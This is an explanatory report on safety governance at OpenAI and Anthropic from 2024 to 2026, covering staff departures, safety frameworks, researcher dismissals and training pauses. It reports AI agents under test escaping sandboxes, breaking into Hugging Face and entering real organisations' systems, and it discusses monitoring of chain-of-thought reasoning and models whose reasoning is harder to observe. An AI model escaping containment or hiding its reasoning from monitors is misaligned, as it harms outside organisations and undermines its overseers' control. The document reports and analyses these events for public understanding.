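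The available headcounts of OpenAI's safety staff differ because they cover different work. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Three months later Lilian Weng, who was leaving as vice president for research and safety, said the company's safety systems unit had more than 80 people. Her unit also worked on the safety of current products, such as preventing a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, while Kokotajlo was counting people who prepared for systems that do not yet exist. The figures can both be right if OpenAI hired for product safety while people left AGI safety. OpenAI was also growing fast, and neither figure shows what share of its staff worked on safety.

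In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left at the same time to do independent research. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, a group of six or seven people, and gave its leader the title of chief futurist. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described his exit as one of many departures and team closures.

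The company replaced Heidecke with one executive in charge of both research and safety, as Chen (2026) also reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Merging the roles could give safety staff an earlier say in how the company builds models, which a separate team often lacks. It could also leave the person responsible for fast progress to settle disputes about caution. The new arrangement faced its first serious test ten days after the news of the merger, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

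Some people left OpenAI for reasons other than losing an argument about safety. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over much of the alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and said he was not leaving over a lack of support for alignment research. Anthropic also hired Leike. Such moves weaken OpenAI's safety staff but not the field, and people in a small, sought-after speciality often change employers. Brundage left because he wanted more freedom to publish. But Leike and Kokotajlo described losing arguments over priorities, and both were close enough to those arguments to know. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, David Robinson, the safety leader who resigned in 2026, raised another concern, saying that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

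### What the 2025 restructuring changed

Investors disliked the charity's control of OpenAI's business, and in 2024 the company began planning to end it. Former employees, civic groups and researchers including Geoffrey Hinton asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Both officials had a say because they supervise charities, and OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware. In May 2025 the company announced that the charity would stay in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two offices. By the standards of process tracing, this is fairly good evidence of influence, because the critics asked for a specific result, officials with legal power took up the matter, and the company changed its plan and attributed the change to those conversations. How much the critics added is less certain, since the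 attorneys general might have objected without them.

The final arrangement took effect on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation controls the Group regardless of its shareholding, because it alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can also remove them. At first, however, almost the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation could hardly restrain the company.

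The attorneys general tried to reduce that problem for decisions about safety. Delaware's Kathy Jennings made these conditions part of her decision not to object:

- On matters of safety and security, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests against it.
- The Foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards, including a halt to the release of a model that the company's own rules would allow.
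- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the Group's board meetings, but cannot be one of the Group's directors.
- Within a year the Foundation must have at least two directors, counting that chair, who do not sit on the Group's board.
- The company must give her office notice of significant changes to its governance.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with similar terms. According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's concessions included agreeing to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and remain in California.

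OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, days after disbanding its Superalignment team, and Altman was one of its members. That September he left the committee, Kolter became chair, and the board gave it authority to delay a release. Until the 2025 agreements, the board could have removed that authority by voting to abolish the committee. Now the company would also have to answer to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are independent of it.

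On paper, safety-minded people gained a power that Toner and McCauley never had. The old board could stop a dangerous release only by overruling or dismissing the chief executive, while the committee can stop one model and leave management in place. Staff would probably find that easier to accept. But this power covers releases, and the attack on Hugging Face came from models in testing, one of which OpenAI had not released. The committee can also require safeguards in testing, but only if managers tell it what is happening there, and in 2023 the directors had complained about the information they got from management.

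### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Under the April 2025 version, the company tests models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, managers decide, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

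The 2025 version added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

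The argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already use a rival's model to attack power stations, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding an equally capable model, and it loses customers to the less careful company. But a second dangerous model may have different weaknesses or reach different users, so the harm it adds may not be small. The clause also weakens each company's reason to hold out, because if every developer reserves the right to follow the least careful one, that developer can lower the standard for all. The four conditions guard against this only as well as OpenAI applies them, since the company itself decides whether it has met them. For safety advocates, the clause is a loss because it makes the written rules less strict, though it is a smaller loss than if OpenAI had silently abandoned them.

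OpenAI's changes in August 2026 went in the opposite direction. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company presented this as part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused some training and introduced new monitoring. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine a model's reasoning and tool use. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead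 at about 20 percent.

This happens to be the same figure as in the Superalignment pledge. The computing power now goes to monitoring models that OpenAI already uses, whereas Superalignment was meant to do research for later models. Still, a company that devotes this much computing power to monitoring has made a real sacrifice for safety. Its motive is harder to establish, since the attack alone might have prompted the monitoring.

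The framework did constrain a release that autumn. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified the company's own new flagship model, Astra, as the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which brought stricter safeguards into force. Safety staff had written the rule years earlier, and it still had an effect after many of them had left.

### The dismissals of October 2026

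On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR when it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's part of the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety research can keep up. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter the three published a week after their dismissal, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing that summer.

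The dispute began with a technical question about how models reason. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read these steps for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive. Newer designs might let a model do more of its reasoning internally, which could make it more capable but harder to monitor. In August Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, and that he had sent Greenblatt a version of the proposal without company secrets.

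On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. About a week later the company called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

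OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. In a statement of 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR that there had been several violations, not all of them involving work with the outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings.

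The researchers say that they received no written reasons and that the explanations they heard did not make sense. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its case against Wang particularly unclear. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

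Neither account can be checked without the evidence OpenAI has kept private. The company had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, and an employer that finds staff using disappearing messages with a suspected recipient has grounds for concern. OpenAI also generally keeps details of dismissals private, so its silence proves little. But the three researchers had spent months arguing for limits on a type of model that may be commercially valuable, and two of them had helped outsiders document an embarrassing failure. The known facts fit a retaliatory dismissal, a justified one, or a poor investigation by a nervous company. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as wishing it were only the last of these.

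The effect on other employees depends less on the motive. Korbak and colleagues wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". If staff do not know which conversation with an auditor broke the rules, the careful ones will talk to auditors less, even if OpenAI acted fairly. The only evidence that this has happened is what the three say they heard from former colleagues. An earlier case was Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, which he disputed by saying that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

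Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, and asked for clear rules on working with outsiders. The public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. The letter closes with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a phrase hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 to press for Altman's return. This time employees did not threaten to resign en masse. Three researchers matter less to the company's survival than its chief executive did, and no rival had offered to hire everyone who left with them.

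### Outside assessors and a lawsuit

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will see some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

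The terms fall short of Altman's pledge on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the pilots are short, that the assessors cannot use the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, although METR had proposed a broader survey. Another condition, which bears directly on the chilling effect, is that Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The three dismissed researchers regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

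On the day of that announcement, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

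Bonta was also a party to the 2025 agreement that required a safety committee, but he based the suit on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance. He asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would be a small sum for OpenAI unless a court counted a very large number of violations, and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged conduct. He also seeks court orders requiring the company to change how it tests its models. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee already has the authority to demand such changes.

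## Anthropic's safety promises under pressure, compared with its rivals'

Anthropic is the frontier developer where safety-minded people are most likely to have a say, because they founded it. In 2020 its seven founders left OpenAI, where safety staff had to persuade managers who had other priorities. Anthropic's managers had promised caution, but since 2023 competitors, the Pentagon and the prospect of public shareholders have all made that promise harder to keep.

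### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, the first framework of its kind from any company, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day, which could produce some information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be useful. A model reached level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

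Each level called for two sets of safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that criminal hackers would probably fail to steal them and a state could steal them only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, outside experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

Anthropic could not test a model continuously during training, so it left a margin for error. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If danger begins at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that just passes at 99 units would be tested again at 396, before it reaches 600.

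Anthropic's policy was to stop training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

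Outside safety researchers had a documented part in Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic wrote that the commitments followed a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice". Few claims of influence in this field have such direct support in the text of the decision.

From the start, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company could imagine loosening it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI project. But in a footnote, Anthropic ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were already just as dangerous.

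Anthropic loosened several details of its policy over the next two years. In October 2024 it admitted to small lapses, including an evaluation finished three days late and tests in one area that it had not designed to provide the sixfold margin. The new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. In May 2025 the company stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. The policy therefore led Anthropic to add protections to a product, although the company had just made one requirement easier to meet. The central promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described a commitment not to train or deploy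 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated 8 July.

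| | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever the safeguards for a model's level are not ready | Only for models that can automate AI research, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| A model that helps with biological weapons | No training or release until the safeguards are ready | Protections at least as strong as those of level 3, with no promise to stop |
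| Rivals' dangerous models | Do not excuse Anthropic's own | May help to justify going ahead, if the board and the Trust approve |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific measures, which Anthropic would define one level in advance | A strong argument that the model is safe, as a recommendation to the whole industry |

The first row contains two conditions, and the one about automated research has received less attention than the one about competitors. Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the speed means multiplying it by 81. In July Anthropic added that a model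 would not cross the threshold if AI tools merely kept progress steady as other sources of progress ran out. A model could therefore be very dangerous in a terrorist's hands without triggering any duty to delay.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models too but can all show strong safeguards, Anthropic must delay until its own are as good. In a close race against careless rivals, it has no duty to delay. It has said since April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

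In return, the company took on new reporting duties. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals. It grades itself on these in public but does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around Claude's biological-weapons filters better than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports a newer goal, a policy proposal on the speed of AI development.

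Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it must describe what it has done to get governments to act. Outside experts must review the report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, however, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

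These reports give outsiders more information than the 2023 policy did, but the chief executive and one appointed officer still decide whether the risk is acceptable, except where the comparison with rivals plays a major role. GovAI, a research institute, valued the transparency but pointed out that it still depends largely on the company's own reporting.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have brought stricter duties. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have withdrawn a burdensome promise because it would soon have had to keep it. It may also, or instead, have learned that its tests could no longer settle the question, in which case a rule based on them would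 have worked badly.

### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so one company's pause would remove only that company's share. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful company would also lose access to the newest models for safety research, and governments would pay it less attention as a result. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

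The argument holds only if three things are true. Rivals must be close behind, since otherwise Anthropic could pause without losing much. They must also be unwilling to pause too, even though a leading company's announcement that its own model was too dangerous might alarm regulators and customers. And Anthropic must really be more careful than the companies that would overtake it, which is the hardest condition to check because every developer believes it about itself. If every developer reasons that its own restraint would make things worse, none of them will ever stop.

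A company that is six months ahead gives up something valuable if it spends those months on safety. Critics therefore slightly overstate the weakness of the new text when they reply that a commitment does not count as a promise if the company keeps it only when it has nothing to lose. But the company cannot lose more than its lead, and it decides for itself how large that lead is. The old promise applied even if rivals passed Anthropic, which is when outsiders had most reason to want a commitment made in advance.

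It is unclear whether Anthropic would ever have kept the old promise. GovAI concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. This is persuasive if the promise was already empty. But if it had some force, for instance because staff could cite it in arguments with executives, then they lost some leverage when Anthropic dropped it. Nobody outside the company can tell how often staff cited it.

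Anthropic's wider strategy makes its position harder to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company spread because recruits and customers ask for them elsewhere. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. But if rivals copy Anthropic's good example, they may also copy a weaker one, and GovAI feared they would use the rewrite as an excuse. Anthropic's strategy and its position are consistent only if rivals will copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing reports, but not those that require a lot, such as stopping. That is plausible, but if so, setting an example will not produce the restraint that matters most.

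Amodei also concedes that a leading company can raise other companies' safety standards but speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a bad trade-off if the leader's own safety standard is far too low. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices for safety and sometimes does not. One such sacrifice was the six-week training delay it announced in November 2026, which its written policy did not require.

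### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week as the rewrite, Anthropic refused to give way to the US government, which was a clearer case of a company accepting a loss to keep a principle. The Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department demanded that its AI suppliers allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department answered that it had no plans for illegal surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

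Anthropic let the department's deadline pass on 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that power mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The designation threatened more than one contract, because it would bar military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

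Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. Anthropic thus protected most of its civilian business but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts that spring.

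By September, relations had recovered enough for Anthropic to sign Trump's voluntary accord on AI safety, along with several rivals. But investors still had reason to worry. When the company filed to sell shares in October, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) named the president as a risk in its headline.

The direct financial cost was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the whole contract was worth little more than 1 percent of that. A young company with one large government customer could not have refused so easily. The episode also shows that a single refusal does little to restrain a government that can turn to other suppliers. Anthropic kept its own models out of two uses, but it would have influenced military policy only if the department had accepted the same limits from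 every supplier.

The case is in some tension with the argument for the new RSP. Anthropic held its position even though a competitor was ready to take the Pentagon's business, so it evidently does not always treat a rival's willingness to go ahead as a reason to do the same. The difference may be one of scale, since losing a contract does a company much less harm than falling behind in building better models.

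### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock-market listing

Anthropic's founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The Trust has five trustees, and its chair in October 2026 was Neil "Buddy" Shah, a specialist in global health. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public, sets out how the Trust shares power with the founders.

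The Trust holds a special share that earns no money and only lets it elect and remove certain directors. The founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, no matter how many shares the public buys. Partners such as Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

The Trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must agree to that director's appointment or removal, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust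 Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need four directors. They can replace the three they elect, but if the seventh sided with Amodei, they would need the committee's agreement to remove that director.

So the Trust has a majority on paper, but that majority may not hold in a crisis. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, goes further and says the founders can overrule the Trust if employees, who have a special class of votes, agree. He also sees the Trust as a body for good corporate governance, with no particular strength in AI safety. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Head Topics' source that the Trust could hold the company to account on safety only up to a point.

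The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman suggests that Anthropic's trustees would also struggle to remove a popular founder with six allies at the top of the company. The trustees could do more with smaller powers, such as the right to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, because using them would not threaten the company's survival.

If fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share that gives them control disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, says the board already has a safety and risk committee. Its two members in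 October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official of Trump's first White House.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion that day and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. New shareholders cannot vote the founders out. Before they bought, the company warned them that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to a copy of its filing described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

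Anthropic also faces financial pressure that doesn't depend on votes. It has signed cloud-computing agreements worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. He puts all its computing commitments at about $800 billion. In June it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. If the payments were spread evenly, that would cover one to three years of them without any revenue. Anthropic could keep selling existing models during a pause in training, so it could afford to halt for months, as it promised in 2023. A halt of several years would be much harder to afford, because customers would probably leave for rivals' newer models while the bills continued.

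The filing gives investors another reason to expect Anthropic to move fast. On thezvi's reading, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The training delay five weeks later showed that it would slow down at least a little on its own.

### How other companies compare

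Anthropic's new policy brought it closer to its rivals. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind had already described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI added its clause about less careful competitors two months later. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had contained a milder warning of this kind, but for another year the company kept its general promise to stop. Meta, which few people regard as cautious, promised in February 2025 to halt work on a model if it found a critical risk that it could not reduce. It defined such a risk narrowly, requiring that the model enable a specific catastrophe that nobody could bring about without it.

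In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to measure whether AI companies keep their promises. Their paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring sheet and applied it to the 16 companies that had signed them, using only what each had made public. The average score was a little over 50 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

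The scores measure public evidence, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero, even though companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. The study still undermines the idea that voluntary promises let the public hold companies to account, since the public can't check whether a company has kept a promise if it discloses nothing. OpenAI's first place is also a reason to be cautious about such rankings, because the White House commitments did not cover its treatment of the Superalignment team.

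The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares companies more broadly. A panel of outside experts grades them in areas that include risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI, using evidence the institute collects from public documents and a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, among them xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

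Those grades predate Anthropic's rewrite, so its C+ reflects a policy that still contained the general promise to stop. The grades also reflect the views of the people who commissioned them. The institute organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause, and one of the graders, Stuart Russell, signed it. Graders who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system will give low marks to any company trying to build one. The ranking is more informative than the grades, because the same strict standard applied to every company, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was small enough that both received a C+.

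## The training pauses and cancelled release of 2026

No leading developer responded to the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause by announcing one. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed some of their work, apparently without a government order. This is the best available evidence against the claim that safety-minded actors have lost influence inside companies, because the companies lose time in a close race when they delay.

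The background was a series of incidents in which AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered real organisations' systems. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

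### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining work case by case, according to its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

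On 7 August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, which had played no part in the attack, because early evidence suggested that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

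| Interruption | Trigger | Scope | Length | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | By 18 August |
| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra | Signs of Critical cyber capability | Parts of one model's development and release | About four weeks from 7 August | Rollout began 3 September |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber capability | Large-scale reinforcement learning for later versions of Astra | More than two weeks | Restarted 28 August |
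| Anthropic's summer halts | Probably its own test incidents | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unclear |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Meta | One model's release | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days from 20 September | 1 October |
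| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | One model's public release | Never released | Cancelled 28 September; successor released 17 November |
| Anthropic's autumn delay | A wish to improve safety | Training and release of advanced models | Six weeks, announced in November | Mid-December at the earliest |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic described its summer halts in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

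All of OpenAI's large interruptions had ended by October, though the company said on 1 September that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI still released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the September pause, according to the dates in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November. By then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports.

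OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Before the October restart, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

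### Calls for a slower pace

Some of the pressure came from employees, through the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the OpenAI staff petition for slower development. The petition had 394 signatures, so managers must have known about it. This does not show that they acted on it, since OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face attack for much of the same period.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Texas Public Radio credits him with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared four days later, which is consistent with that account, but he may have begun writing it before Coxon resigned. Coxon's example may also have encouraged others to leave.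 thezvi reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

Amodei proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the speed of its progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. It could not take the second alone, and on coordination it has so far promised only a policy proposal.

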